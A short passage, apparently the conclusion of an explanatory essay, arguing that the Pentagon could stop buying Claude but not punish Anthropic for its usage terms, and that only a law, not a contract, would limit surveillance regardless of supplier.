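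On balance, the Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude but not to punish Anthropic for its terms. Barring such punishment protects a supplier's freedom to refuse some uses, but does little for the people the two bans were meant to protect. A contractual ban on surveillance binds only the customer who signs it, and the Pentagon can switch to a model with weaker terms. Only a law would limit the surveillance regardless of which company supplied the model.
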